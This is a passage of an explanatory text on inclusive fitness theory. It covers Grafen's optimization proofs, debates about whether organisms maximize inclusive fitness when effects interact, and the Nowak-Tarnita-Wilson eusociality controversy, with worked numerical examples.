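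The agent in the programme also uses information perfectly. Grafen's 2006 paper gives the example of an animal that can eat or hide. Hiding gives it a fitness of 0.9. Eating gives it 1.05 if a predator is far away, but only 0.84 if the predator is near, because the predator then catches it one time in five. Eating is better unless the chance that the predator is near exceeds about 71%.

The animal can also hear the reeds rustle. Suppose the predator is nearby half the time, and the reeds rustle loudly 80% of the time when it is nearby and 20% when it is far away. After a loud rustle, the chance that the predator is nearby is 80%, so the animal should hide. After a quiet rustle, the chance is 20%, so it should eat. This rule gives an average fitness of 0.954, compared with 0.945 for always eating.

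An animal that solves the programme acts as if it began with the correct probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. To do this, it needs only an inherited tendency to hide when the reeds are loud. "Optimal" means the best of the feasible strategies, which may all be poor. If the animal were deaf, for example, the feasible set would contain only strategies that ignore the sound, and always eating would be optimal.

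### The proof for inclusive fitness

The 2006 proof starts from neighbour-modulated fitness in an additive model like Hamilton's. Grafen sorts the recipients of each individual's behaviour into roles, such as full sibling or neighbour, with a separate role for the actor.

Price's equation adds up the effects that each recipient experiences, multiplied by how far the recipient's genetic value differs from the population average. Since this is only a sum, Grafen can regroup its terms by the actors that cause the effects. He then gives each role a number, r, and adds and subtracts the same quantity so that part of the sum becomes a covariance with the actor's genetic value. With one role besides the actor, and fair inheritance, the result is

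w̄ Δḡ = Cov(g, s + rh) + H

where s is an individual's effect on its own fitness, h is its total effect on others, and H is a leftover term:

H = E( Σ [(g′ − ḡ) − r(g − ḡ)] b )

The sum covers all of an actor's recipients, g′ is a recipient's genetic value, and b is the effect on that recipient. E is the average of these sums over all individuals in the population. If there are more roles, each has its own r and leftover term. Grafen calls the total of the leftover terms the "Hamilton residual".

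The earlier population of 800 pairs illustrates the leftover term. Each of the 800 carriers gives up 1 offspring to add 3 to its partner's total. A carrier's genetic value is 0.5 above the average, and a non-carrier's is 0.5 below. The carriers help 600 carriers and 200 non-carriers, which adds 3 × (600 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.5) = 600 to the sum. The offspring they give up subtract 800 × 0.5 = 400, leaving 200. Dividing this by 1,600 individuals and by the average fitness of 2 gives the same rise in frequency as before, 0.0625.

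If each effect counts towards its actor instead, the 2,400 extra offspring contribute 2,400 × 0.5 × r = 1,200r. The leftover term makes up any difference from the 600 in the first calculation:

| Value chosen for r | Inclusive-fitness part | Leftover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.25 | −100 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 800 | −600 | 200 |

The total is correct for any r, but the inclusive-fitness part equals the total only when r is 0.5. When r is 0.25, the inclusive-fitness part has the wrong sign. Relatedness is the value of r that makes the leftover term zero or negligible. A biologist who knows all the genotypes and effects can normally choose r so that this term is exactly zero. A value of r calculated from a pedigree makes the term zero on average if selection is weak.

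Once the leftover term is negligible, the change in every genetic value is a covariance with the inclusive-fitness effect, s + rh. This has the same form as link 3, and Grafen proves the other links much as before. The new maximand is the expected inclusive-fitness effect divided by the population's average neighbour-modulated fitness.

The result covers more than Hamilton's rule, which applies to one behaviour at a time. Grafen recommended the rule over inclusive fitness in 1985 because it was easier to apply, but it leaves open whether selection pulls an animal's various behaviours in different directions. In the 2006 proof, an animal can feed its siblings, warn its neighbours and steal from its cousins, and selection on all the genes the proof covers favours the same total, the animal's inclusive fitness. This is why Grafen expects an animal's organs and behaviours to work together as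 if they had a common goal.

### The conditions

The proof depends on five main conditions:

| Condition | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| Additivity: the effects of different individuals add up | Two helpers together can drive off a predator that neither could drive off alone |
| Actor's control: an effect depends only on the actor's phenotype | The same meal adds more to the fitness of a recipient that digests it better |
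| No frequency dependence | Fighting for food pays when fighters are rare but not when they are common |
| Universal strategic equivalence: averaged over chance, all individuals face the same set of problems | Large and small females have different options |
| One family of genes: all the genes share one transmission pattern and one set of relatednesses | A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son |

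Strategic equivalence allows for luck. Lightning may kill some plants and spare others, provided that all had the same chance of being struck. Lasting differences are harder to include, and Grafen gives a hypothetical example based on ants, bees and wasps whose daughters build nests together. A lone female can either have two daughters or help her sister to have four instead of two. With a relatedness of ¾, helping seems to be worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 daughters, which is less than the two she gives up.

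But suppose that two daughters have a 10% chance of founding a nest and four have a 60% chance. A female who helps her sister raise four daughters instead of two then gives up 0.1 nests and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If her sister had no other daughters, the same help would be worth only 0.075 nests, so the female should breed. Females whose sisters have families of different sizes therefore face different problems, and a single programme cannot represent them all.

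The condition on genes is necessary because different parts of the genome can be selected to maximize different quantities. If a man has two sons and a daughter, genes on his ordinary chromosomes can pass to all three children. Those on his X chromosome can pass only to his daughter, those on his Y chromosome only to his sons, and those in his mitochondria to none of them. Grafen expects the ordinary chromosomes to prevail in such conflicts because they carry by far the most genes, and complex adaptations require many genes.

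He uses the same reasoning to explain why kinship matters more than other sources of genetic similarity. A green-beard gene raises relatedness in only a small part of the genome. Many genes can contribute to the same adaptation when relatedness is consistent across large parts of the genome, and kinship is the most likely cause of such consistency.

Grafen also assumes that there is no mutation, that every copy of a gene has an equal chance of transmission, and that generations do not overlap. The population must be large enough that one mutant hardly changes the population's average fitness.

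### Applying the links to the sickle-cell allele

The earlier sickle-cell example tests the non-social links. At equilibrium, only about a fifth of the population has the fittest genotype, with one copy of the allele.

Link 3 applies because people differ in fitness at this equilibrium. The sickle-cell allele has zero covariance with fitness, so its frequency is not expected to change, as is correct at equilibrium. There is still scope for selection, because an imaginary gene carried only by people with one copy of the allele would rise in frequency from 20% to 22%. There is also potential for positive selection, because a mutation that protected every carrier without causing anaemia would spread. Link 4 therefore does not apply, and the proof does not imply that everyone should have the best phenotype.

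Now suppose that everyone has one copy. All individuals are optimal, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection, and links 1 and 4 both hold. But random mating leaves only half of the next generation with one copy, so the population moves away from the optimum even though the links held throughout.

Birch uses cases like these to argue that the absence of scope and potential for selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. The first population has both at a stable equilibrium, while the second has neither and is not at one. The links therefore do not establish that individuals have their best feasible option at all stable equilibria and only at stable equilibria. Hammerstein's streetcar argument cannot make up for this, because it relies on new mutations, which Grafen's proofs exclude.

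Birch also denies that the links show populations moving reliably towards an optimum. Link 3 describes change over one generation, and such changes may not add up to steady improvement over many generations.

### Grafen and his critics

In a 2014 overview of the project, Grafen acknowledged that a population of optimal individuals can move far from the optimum, but he still saw "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", with exceptions in particular circumstances. Birch, who quotes this passage, thinks it overstates what the links imply. Grafen was more cautious in a 2008 paper, where he wrote that the results do not directly show when, or even whether, we should expect optimal individuals.

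In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) question Grafen's basis for calling the awkward cases exceptional, since interactions between genes are common. Behavioural ecologists assume that mutation can supply a wide range of phenotypes and that genetics will not stop the best one from spreading. The links would hold even if both assumptions were false. Okasha and Paternotte accept that the success of research based on these assumptions may justify them, but that justification does not come from the links.

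Grafen's overview contained a possible answer to this objection. He distinguished links that hold substantively from links that hold trivially because their "if" clauses are false. In the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, links 1 and 2 hold only trivially. He suggested that behavioural ecologists need the links to hold substantively. Okasha and Paternotte replied that exactly one of the "if" clauses of links 1, 2 and 3 is true in any given case, so the other two links always hold trivially. The distinction therefore cannot separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones.

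They also question the use of imaginary genes. People at the sickle-cell equilibrium differ in fitness, but there would be no scope for selection if only real genes counted. Link 3 as Grafen stated it in 2002 would then be false. The version in his 2014 overview avoids this problem because it includes only the claim that each gene frequency changes by its covariance with the maximand.

Okasha and Paternotte think the links may be more useful as axioms that any definition of fitness should satisfy, a reading Grafen welcomed in his reply to the commentaries. Link 3 alone determines the maximand, apart from an added constant. If two quantities had the same covariance with every possible genetic value, their difference would have zero covariance with every such value, including itself, so it would be the same for every individual.

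Sarkar questioned the project over frequency-dependent selection. He argued partly that such selection usually does not maximize average fitness, a point answered by Grafen's distinction between individuals and populations. But the 2002 and 2006 proofs exclude frequency dependence, so they leave the rest of Sarkar's argument unanswered.

Birch describes a possible solution from Gardner and Welch (2011), which is to treat the current mix of strategies as part of the environment all individuals share. Each strategy then has a definite fitness in any one generation. But the best strategy may change as soon as the mix does, so a population could follow the links in every generation without settling on an optimum.

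Sarkar also asked whether selection on inclusive fitness still counts as individual selection, the process the project set out to connect with good design. In the 2006 programme the individual is the agent, but the quantity it maximizes includes effects on the offspring of others. The answer depends on whether "individual selection" means that the individual is the agent or that only its own offspring count.

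There is also a broader dispute about whether the project captures Darwin's explanation of design in nature. *Has Grafen formalized Darwin?* (Birch 2014) examines Grafen's aim of putting a modern version of Darwin's central argument into mathematical form. Birch later described this commentary as critical of the claim that the links achieve that aim. In his reply, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admitted that he had somewhat oversold the project, particularly over whether it claims to consider all organic design. He left open whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design, but rejected all claims of substantive technical error. The main objections of Birch and of Okasha and Paternotte don't depend on such an error, because they concern what follows from the links.

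### Later extensions

In a second paper in 2006, Grafen allowed for offspring of different classes, such as sexes or sizes, and weighted each class by its expected contribution to future generations. In 2014 Batty, Crewe, Grafen and Gratwick extended the non-social results to overlapping generations. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen published a version in 2018 for random environments in which the mix of classes fluctuates.

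Grafen has also applied the results to other researchers' models. In 2007 he reinterpreted two models of cooperation, one in groups of varying size and one on a circular network, and argued that inclusive fitness explained both. He planned to eventually combine social behaviour, classes and overlapping generations in a single model.

Grafen looked for links that hold under as few assumptions as possible. Birch instead recommends starting with an optimization programme and asking which mating systems, mutation rates and kinds of social interaction would reliably lead organisms to solve it. Biologists could then check whether a trait that looks optimal today evolved under those conditions.

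## Do organisms maximize inclusive fitness when effects interact or selection is strong?

Grafen's 2006 proof assumes that the effects of different individuals add up. When effects interact, the most obvious way to calculate an individual's inclusive fitness can predict the wrong behaviour. Biologists disagree about whether any other quantity defined for an individual can replace it.

### Hawks and doves that are related

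In the earlier Hawk–Dove game, where two doves gain 1 offspring each and two hawks lose 1 each on average, unrelated animals play hawk half the time. Relatives should fight less, because each shares genes with the other's offspring.

In 1971 Hamilton suggested working out how much less by adding r times the opponent's payoff to each animal's own payoff, then finding the equilibrium of the new game. If the opponents are half-siblings, r is ¼. A hawk still scores 2 against a dove, and the dove now scores 0.5. Two doves score 1.25 each, and two hawks score −1.25 each. Hawks and doves then do equally well when 30% of the animals are hawks.

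Grafen pointed out in 1979 that this answer is wrong if every animal is born either a hawk or a dove. Relatives tend to inherit the same strategy, so hawks meet other hawks more often than doves do. When 30% of the animals are hawks, hawks average 0.575 offspring from these contests and doves average 0.775. Hawks therefore become rarer until they make up one-sixth of the population, at which point both types average 0.875. W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted the correction. They called Grafen's measure "personal fitness"; it is the average neighbour-modulated fitness of the animals that follow a strategy.

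### Two goals for an agent

The same problem arises in the earlier population of pairs, where relatedness is 0.5, if each partner loses 0.7 offspring when both help. Selection then brings the share of altruists to about 0.43.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, ask whether organisms in such a population behave like rational players with a fixed goal. They give the players a goal, find the Nash equilibria, and compare these with the outcome of selection. If E(S, T) is the number of offspring of an individual that does S while its partner does T, the two main candidates are:

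Weighted sum = E(S, T) + rE(T, S)

Grafen's payoff = rE(S, S) + (1 − r)E(S, T)

The weighted sum adds r times the partner's offspring to the individual's own. Grafen's payoff gives a weight of r to the offspring the individual would have if its partner acted the same way, and 1 − r to the offspring it actually has.

| Individual | Partner | Own offspring | Weighted sum | Grafen's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
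| Helps | Helps | 2.3 | 3.45 | 2.3 |
| Helps | Doesn't help | 0 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Doesn't help | Helps | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With either goal, an agent should help only if its partner doesn't. At equilibrium, each agent therefore helps with some probability. This probability is about 0.48 if agents maximize the weighted sum and about 0.43 if they maximize Grafen's payoff. The second figure matches the share of altruists that selection produces.

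Okasha and Martens prove that this agreement is general for two-player games of this form. If d is the extra effect when both partners help (−0.7 here), altruists and non-altruists have equal fitness when the share of altruists is

p = [c − r(b + d)] / [d(1 − r)]

Agents that maximize Grafen's payoff have a mixed equilibrium at the same value, while those that maximize the weighted sum have one at (c − rb) / [d(1 + r)]. When d is zero, both goals give helping an advantage of rb − c, which is 0.5 in the example, whatever the partner does. An animal's behaviour in an additive game therefore cannot show which of the two quantities it appears to maximize.

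One could try to keep the weighted sum by taking its costs and benefits from a regression. At an altruist frequency of 0.43, the cost is 1.33 and the benefit is 2.67, so an agent would be indifferent between helping and not helping. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that any symmetric game can be rewritten as an additive one without changing how selection acts, if the payoffs may depend on frequency. Okasha and Martens reject such payoffs as a goal, because a goal that changes with gene frequencies would make the comparison with a rational agent trivial. For the same reason, they assume that r stays constant while the behaviour evolves. They conclude that biologists must work out the maximand case by case, an approach that Paternotte (2020) calls "local".

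The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull reached the same formula in 2013 by letting preferences evolve instead of actions. In their model, individuals cannot observe one another's preferences, but those with the same preferences tend to meet. The preferences that resist invasion combine an individual's own payoff with the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight on the second payoff equals the degree of assortment, which corresponds to r. Alger and Weibull called this agent *Homo moralis* because it partly considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

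An agent with this goal reasons as if its partner would copy it with probability r. Like Rubin's earlier calculation, this reasoning treats an individual's choice as a sign of what its partner will do. It gives the right prediction because carriers of an allele tend to meet one another, though no carrier can cause this by its choice.

### Animals that help some of the time

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, object that the weighted sum is not Hamilton's quantity. It counts all of a partner's offspring, including those that the individual did nothing to cause. They replace it with

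E(S, T) + r[E(T, S) − E(T, T)]

where T is the usual behaviour in the population. This counts only the difference that the individual makes to its partner by doing S instead of T. The correction does not change which behaviour is best, however, because the subtracted term is the same whatever the individual does.

Levin and Grafen's other, more important objection is that Okasha and Martens let rational players choose a probability of helping, while the organisms in their model either always help or never do. Levin and Grafen instead assume that mutations can produce any probability of helping. In a population with 43% altruists, both existing types average 1.64 offspring. A rare mutant that helped half the time would average 1.73, so it would spread. The population is uninvadable only when every individual helps with a probability of about 0.48, as the weighted sum predicts.

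The same is true of the half-siblings in the Hawk–Dove game. If each animal can play hawk some of the time, the uninvadable strategy is to play hawk 30% of the time. If animals are born as one type or the other, one-sixth of them will be hawks. The payoffs and relatedness are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which strategies are feasible.

As in the earlier example of slight mutations, the interaction between two mutants hardly matters here. Levin and Grafen explain that two relatives with an allele that makes them help on one more occasion in a hundred will rarely both depart from the usual behaviour on the same occasion.

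This solution is less complete when mutual help brings a bonus. In van Veelen's earlier example, two helpers have 3 offspring each, two non-helpers have 2 each, and a lone helper has 0.1 while its partner has 3.1. If relatedness is 0.8 and nobody helps, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum would not help, because helping lowers its score by 1.02. A mutant that seldom helps dies out, but one that helps more than 71% of the time averages more than 2 offspring and spreads, because its partner usually carries the same allele. In games like this, individuals maximize their inclusive fitness in any population that mutants cannot invade, but mutants may still be able to invade a population of maximizers.

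### Lehmann and Rousset's three perspectives

In 2014 Lehmann and Rousset showed that a formal maximand can exist without having a clear biological meaning. In one of their models, an animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and neighbours that do so with probability z′ increase the fecundity of survivors. An individual's expected fecundity is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where a is the strength of the benefit. If mutations are slight, selection leads to the value of z that maximizes

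log(1 − z) + r log(1 + az)

The published formula mistakenly has a minus sign before the first logarithm, but the solution is correct. For a = 5 and r = 0.5, animals sacrifice themselves with probability 0.2. Neither part of the formula measures the offspring of the actor or of the recipient, so Lehmann and Rousset doubted that describing the animals as maximizing it was useful.

In *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2019) give a more favourable answer. They model infinitely many groups of equal size, with limited dispersal between them. Individuals belong to classes, such as queens and workers, and each class can have its own behaviour. All the residents of a class behave alike until a rare mutant appears.

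The mutant's success depends on its invasion fitness, the average number of copies that each copy of the mutant allele leaves per generation. This average covers the whole lineage of copies, once their distribution among classes and groups has settled. A population is uninvadable if no feasible mutant has an invasion fitness above 1, in which case the residents' behaviour is a best reply to itself.

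Lehmann and Rousset compare three ways of expressing this result in terms of individuals:

| Perspective | Effects counted | What is at a maximum in an uninvadable population | Whose fitness it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient-centred | All effects on the carriers' own offspring | The average over all carriers, at any strength of selection | The whole mutant lineage |
| Actor-centred | Effects that carriers in one class cause | The inclusive fitness of that class, at any strength of selection | An average carrier in that class |
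| Rational actor | Effects of one individual's choice, with other individuals' behaviour fixed | The individual's own inclusive fitness, if selection is weak | Each individual |

The recipient-centred calculation adds up the offspring of all the allele's carriers, weighting offspring in different classes by their reproductive value, which is their expected long-term contribution to the gene pool. This gives the right total but explains little about a sterile worker, who has no offspring whatever she does, even though her behaviour affects whether the allele spreads.

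The actor-centred calculation credits the effects to the class that causes them. For a carrier in class a, inclusive fitness is

wₐ = vₐ − cₐ + Σ rₛbₛ

where vₐ is the reproductive value of the class, cₐ is the cost to the carrier of expressing the mutant allele, and bₛ is the benefit to neighbours in class s, whose relatedness to the carrier is rₛ. Costs and benefits are also in units of reproductive value. For a sterile worker, vₐ and cₐ are zero, but helping the queen produces more offspring raises the last term. In an uninvadable population, the behaviour of each class maximizes wₐ given what everyone else does. This is exact even if selection is strong and effects interact, because the costs and benefits come from a regression.

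wₐ is a property of all carriers of the allele in a class, taken together. Changing the allele's effect changes the behaviour of all its carriers, and over several generations this can alter which classes they belong to and who their neighbours are. In Taylor's patches of five females, for example, average relatedness to the young born on a patch is 0.25 if half the young stay and 0.57 if 90% stay. A mutant allele that keeps more young at home therefore gives later carriers more relatives as neighbours. An individual cannot gain more related neighbours by choosing to stay, because its relatedness to its neighbours depends on what its ancestors did.

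Lehmann and Rousset can write down an exact quantity for a single individual to maximize, but in doing so they treat the individual as if it controlled these circumstances. They therefore reject it as a general account of individuals that maximize their own inclusive fitness.

### An individual maximand under weak selection

Suppose a mutation changes behaviour by a small amount, δ. The direct effects on offspring and any change in relatedness are both roughly proportional to δ. Because the benefits are multiplied by relatedness, the effect of changing relatedness on the weighted benefits is roughly proportional to δ². When δ is 0.01, δ² is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

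A first-order approximation leaves out the terms in δ². Relatedness and the distribution of classes then depend only on the residents' behaviour, so an individual's own behaviour does not affect them. Lehmann and Rousset show that each individual then has an inclusive fitness that a biologist can calculate without knowing the individual's genotype. In an uninvadable population, each individual maximizes this quantity if the others do the same. The result covers interactions between behaviours, which Grafen's proof excludes.

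Lehmann and Rousset obtain the same result if the behaviours differ greatly but all have small effects on fitness. This result depends on how they define cost and benefit. In their measure, both come from a regression and include part of the interaction. Small effects on fitness are not enough to justify the weighted sum. If b, c and d in the pair population were all divided by 100, selection would be very weak, but the share of altruists born to help would still settle at 0.43, and agents maximizing the weighted sum would still choose 0.48, because both values depend only on the ratios between b, c and d.

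The model also requires individuals with one copy of the mutant allele to be intermediate between those with two copies and those with none, which rules out cases like the sickle-cell allele. It assumes that animals do not use genetic cues to recognize kin and that a trait does not affect an individual at several stages of its life. Lehmann and Rousset expect that more elaborate models could remove many of these restrictions by keeping track of more circumstances.

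### Individual, lineage or approximation?

Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak argue in *There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual* (2016) that inclusive fitness does not exist for most evolutionary processes, because fitness effects are usually not additive. They report that six recent publications, some by supporters of inclusive fitness, agree with them on the mathematics.

In the pair population, for example, two helpers each lose 0.7 offspring, and there is no obvious way to divide responsibility for these losses between them. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are not additive. The criticism is therefore correct about exact and general definitions, but it does not rule out the approximate definition that Lehmann and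 Rousset derive for weak selection.

In 2013 Allen and colleagues made the broader claim that evolution does not generally maximize inclusive fitness or anything else. Okasha and Martens agree about inclusive fitness, but in their games organisms behave as if they were maximizing Grafen's payoff. Okasha and Martens leave open whether this still holds with several partners, different classes or more realistic genetics.

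Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve proposed in 2016 that fitness belongs to a genetic lineage instead of an individual. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* defines a lineage as all the gene copies that descend from a new mutation. Their proposal fits the exact results of Lehmann and Rousset, since a lineage lasts long enough to change the relatedness and class of its members. But the fitness of a lineage is an average over many individuals in different circumstances, so a biologist can't use it to work out what a particular bird should do.

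Levin and Grafen accept that average offspring number predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. They still prefer inclusive fitness, partly for the reasons discussed earlier, control and ease of measurement, and partly because biologists would otherwise need a new genetic model for every species. Where inclusive fitness fails, they suspect the errors depend on genetic details and follow no consistent pattern, but they say nobody has done the relevant work.

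These are good reasons to use the approximation, but they are not evidence that animals maximize inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that biologists usually cannot test whether animals do this, because they would need the genetic information that is missing in the field. Biologists instead assume that animals maximize inclusive fitness and test the predictions that follow. Successful predictions support the assumption for the behaviours they concern, but do not show how large its errors are for other behaviours.

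### Does selection become weak near an optimum?

Levin and Grafen argue that the approximation will usually be good because the populations biologists study are probably near equilibrium. In such populations, selection should already have removed most inherited differences in behaviour, so those that remain should be small.

The pair population supports part of this argument. When everyone helps with a probability of about 0.48, a mutant that helps 1 percentage point more often has only 0.000035 fewer offspring, while one that never helps has 0.079 fewer. The loss is proportional to the square of the difference in behaviour, so selection is very weak against slight mutations but can be strong against large ones.

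The argument fails if each animal is born either to always help or to never help. When 43% are altruists, altruists and non-altruists have the same average number of offspring, so selection no longer changes the allele's frequency. But the inherited variation is close to its maximum, and relatives still tend to behave alike. The weighted sum is still wrong, at 0.48. The approximation therefore requires inherited differences in behaviour to be small, which an equilibrium does not guarantee.

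Levin and Grafen recognize this exception and suggest how to detect it. If unusual actions clearly tend to occur together in social partners, the organisms may be playing a game with a few distinct strategies. Inclusive fitness may then give the wrong prediction if the effects also interact strongly. They think this is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene is more likely to determine a behaviour. A recent environmental change is another warning sign, because it may leave a population far from equilibrium with a lot of inherited variation.

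Lehmann and Rousset reinterpret Bourke's review of field tests using the idea of a nearby optimum. Near an uninvadable state, rb − c should be close to zero for a slightly higher level of helping. They therefore suggest that the weak tendency towards positive values in the review may indicate that populations are near equilibrium. To measure the importance of kin selection, they recommend using rb itself, which can be large even when rb − c is zero.

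This reasoning applies to slight changes in behaviour, whereas many field studies compare a whole behaviour with its absence. In wild turkeys, for example, researchers compared courting with a partner to courting alone and found that rb was nearly three times c. The turkeys could still be at an optimum, because giving up a useful behaviour altogether can greatly reduce inclusive fitness even when no slight change would increase it. To find out how close they are to an optimum, a biologist would have to measure the effects of small changes in how much the subordinate male helps.

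## What did Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson dispute?

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson made the most public attack on inclusive fitness in *The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature* in August 2010. They argued that the concept needs restrictive assumptions, adds nothing to ordinary models of natural selection, and had explained little in four decades. They also proposed a different account of how eusociality evolved. In eusocial species, such as ants, honey bees and termites, some adults breed while others, the workers, rear the breeders' young and breed little or not at all.

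Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita are mathematical biologists. E. O. Wilson, an authority on ants, had been one of the main proponents of Hamilton's explanation of sterile workers. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, considers Wilson's change of mind one reason the article was so polarizing. In March 2011 *Nature* printed five critical replies, the longest of them signed by 137 biologists.

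### Which assumptions does the theory need?

Nowak and colleagues wrote that inclusive fitness requires weak selection, additive effects between pairs of individuals, and a simple population structure. In one of their examples, a group has three members. Each cooperator gives up c, and receives b only if all three cooperate. If one member stops cooperating while the other two continue, each of those two loses b. If only one of the others was cooperating, neither loses anything. The effect of one individual's behaviour on the others therefore has no fixed size to count towards its inclusive fitness.

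On population structure, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that the effect of a tendency to help depends on how often individuals meet. If two sisters meet once this year and a hundred times next year, their relatedness stays the same, but that effect changes greatly.

Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, which had 137 signatories, that the theory needs none of these assumptions. They described it as a way of dividing natural selection into direct and indirect parts, as general as the genetic theory of selection itself. This is true if the costs and benefits are defined as regression slopes. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) objected in *Nowak et al. reply* that such costs and benefits depend on the whole population and are no longer properties of an individual's behaviour. As with Hamilton's rule, the two sides were arguing about different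 definitions.

In *Much ado about nothing*, also published in 2011, Rousset and Lion identified another difference in definition. In the calculations behind the claim that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", b and c are payoffs, such as the number of young produced. In Hamilton's rule they are changes in fitness over a complete life cycle, including the effects of any competition that the extra young cause.

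In Taylor's patch model, if we measure relatedness against the whole population, Hamilton's rule fails when we count young at birth but holds when we count them after competition.

Taylor's model does support Nowak and colleagues' narrower point that one cannot tell from relatedness alone whether helping will evolve. Defenders of inclusive fitness already knew this, since Taylor published the result in 1992 and signed the 2011 reply.

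### Is it only another way of counting?

As an alternative to inclusive fitness, Nowak and colleagues modelled a finite population with two strategies, in which mutation keeps reintroducing both. They called a strategy favoured if it makes up more than half the population on average over a very long time. They derived a condition for this at any strength of selection, and showed that an inclusive-fitness calculation gives the same condition in a limited set of cases. They concluded that inclusive fitness is an "unnecessary detour" and compared it to the epicycles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the solar system.

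Rousset and Lion replied that the general condition was not new. Peter Taylor and two colleagues had published the same equation for one model in 2007 and traced it to Price. The condition assumes clonal reproduction and a constant population size, and usually only a computer can evaluate it. Rousset and Lion also noted that it has no clear bearing on the model of eusociality in Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's paper.

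Both sides agreed that the two methods give identical predictions wherever both apply. Abbot and colleagues expected this because inclusive fitness theory is based on population genetics. They valued the theory for giving testable predictions when nobody knows the genes behind a trait. The agreement between the methods does not show whether inclusive fitness theory is worth having, because that depends on what a biologist can measure and wants to find out.

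### What had the theory explained?

Nowak and colleagues called the theory's results "meagre". Their main example was the idea that a relatedness of ¾ between sisters explains why eusociality is common in ants, bees and wasps. They pointed out that none of the roughly 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives is eusocial, although all have the same genetic system. They also cited evidence that genetic diversity within a colony, which lowers relatedness, protects honey bees against disease.

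By 2010, criticizing the ¾ argument did little to undermine inclusive fitness theory. Abbot and colleagues replied that biologists already considered it a minor factor. According to Rousset and Lion, Hamilton himself had warned in 1972 against overemphasizing it, while Wilson had described it as central in his 1975 textbook.

Nowak and colleagues also accused researchers of neglecting other hypotheses. In one experiment, young spiders in groups of siblings extracted more food from shared prey than those in mixed groups. The experimenters suggested that spiders hold back their digestive enzymes, which take energy to make, when strangers might benefit. Nowak and colleagues replied that these spiders never live in mixed groups in nature, so they have probably not evolved any response to strangers and may just work together badly. This alternative is reasonable, but it concerns one of only three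 studies that they examined in detail, from a literature that Abbot and colleagues put at thousands of articles.

Abbot and colleagues' main counterexample was sex allocation, the division of resources between sons and daughters. When brothers compete for mates, for example, their mother gains less from each extra son. Abbot and colleagues reported that inclusive fitness theory had explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratio between species and up to 66% within species, whereas the average study in ecology and evolution explains 5.4%. Comparing the best results in one field with the average in another exaggerates the contrast, but 96% is hard to call "meagre". Nowak and colleagues replied that population genetics could explain sex ratios without inclusive fitness, which is an argument about method and doesn't undermine the success of the predictions.

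Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also claimed that no study had carried out an exact inclusive-fitness calculation for an animal population and then tested it. Field studies do rely on rough estimates of what animals would otherwise have done. Rousset and Lion considered it unreasonable to demand an exact calculation, because scientists usually test a theory through its assumptions and predictions. Astronomers, for instance, do not have to measure each force on a planet separately.

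### Daughters that stay at the nest

In the alternative account, the decisive step towards eusociality is acquiring a nest worth defending near a good supply of food. Solitary species acquire such nests, and other useful traits, for reasons unrelated to social life. Some normally solitary bees divide the work when experimenters force them to share a nest. A single mutation that stops daughters from leaving could therefore produce a simple society at once. Selection would then act on the traits that arise when colony members interact, and competition between colonies would later shape the more elaborate castes.

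Nowak and colleagues modelled the step at which daughters stop leaving the nest. In the simplest version, the insects reproduce asexually. Daughters with the ordinary allele always leave to nest alone, while those with the mutant allele stay as workers with probability q. In the main example, a solitary mother produces 0.5 offspring a day and lives for 10 days on average. Having one worker changes neither her birth rate nor her lifespan. With two or more, she produces 4 offspring a day and her daily risk of dying is a tenth as high.

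The mutant allele outcompetes the original one if q is between about 0.36 and 0.9. At lower values, few colonies reach three members, the size at which the benefits begin, and at higher values, too few daughters leave to found new colonies.

In a version of the model with the genetic system of ants, bees and wasps, a recessive mutant allele that started out rare could spread only if q was above about 0.7. Once it was common, it could persist with q as low as 0.26. Nowak and colleagues suggested that this helps explain why eusociality has rarely evolved but has lasted where it did evolve.

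They also concluded that eusociality is hard to evolve, since a sevenfold increase in the queen's birth rate would not have been enough in their example. The increase required depends strongly on how large the colony must be before workers help. If workers never die before the queen, the condition in the asexual model is

b − kd > k(b₀ − d₀)

where b₀ and d₀ are the birth and death rates of a solitary mother, and b and d are those of a queen with enough workers. The number k is 2 if the benefits begin with two colony members (the queen and one worker), 9 if they begin with three, and 28 if they begin with four. With the death rates in the example, the queen's birth rate must rise by a factor of more than 1.6, 7.4 or 23 respectively.

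Nowak and colleagues varied the colony size at which benefits begin, the queen's birth and death rates, and q. In every version of the model, workers helped their own mother, who had mated at most once. Nowak and colleagues nevertheless concluded that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality" and is better explained as its consequence. Rousset and Lion objected that a model cannot show this if relatedness never varies. Herre and Wcislo, and Boomsma and colleagues, made the same objection in two of the shorter replies in *Nature*. Abbot and colleagues thought the model merely confirmed Hamilton's original claim that altruism towards relatives evolves if the benefits are large enough.

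### Varying relatedness in the model

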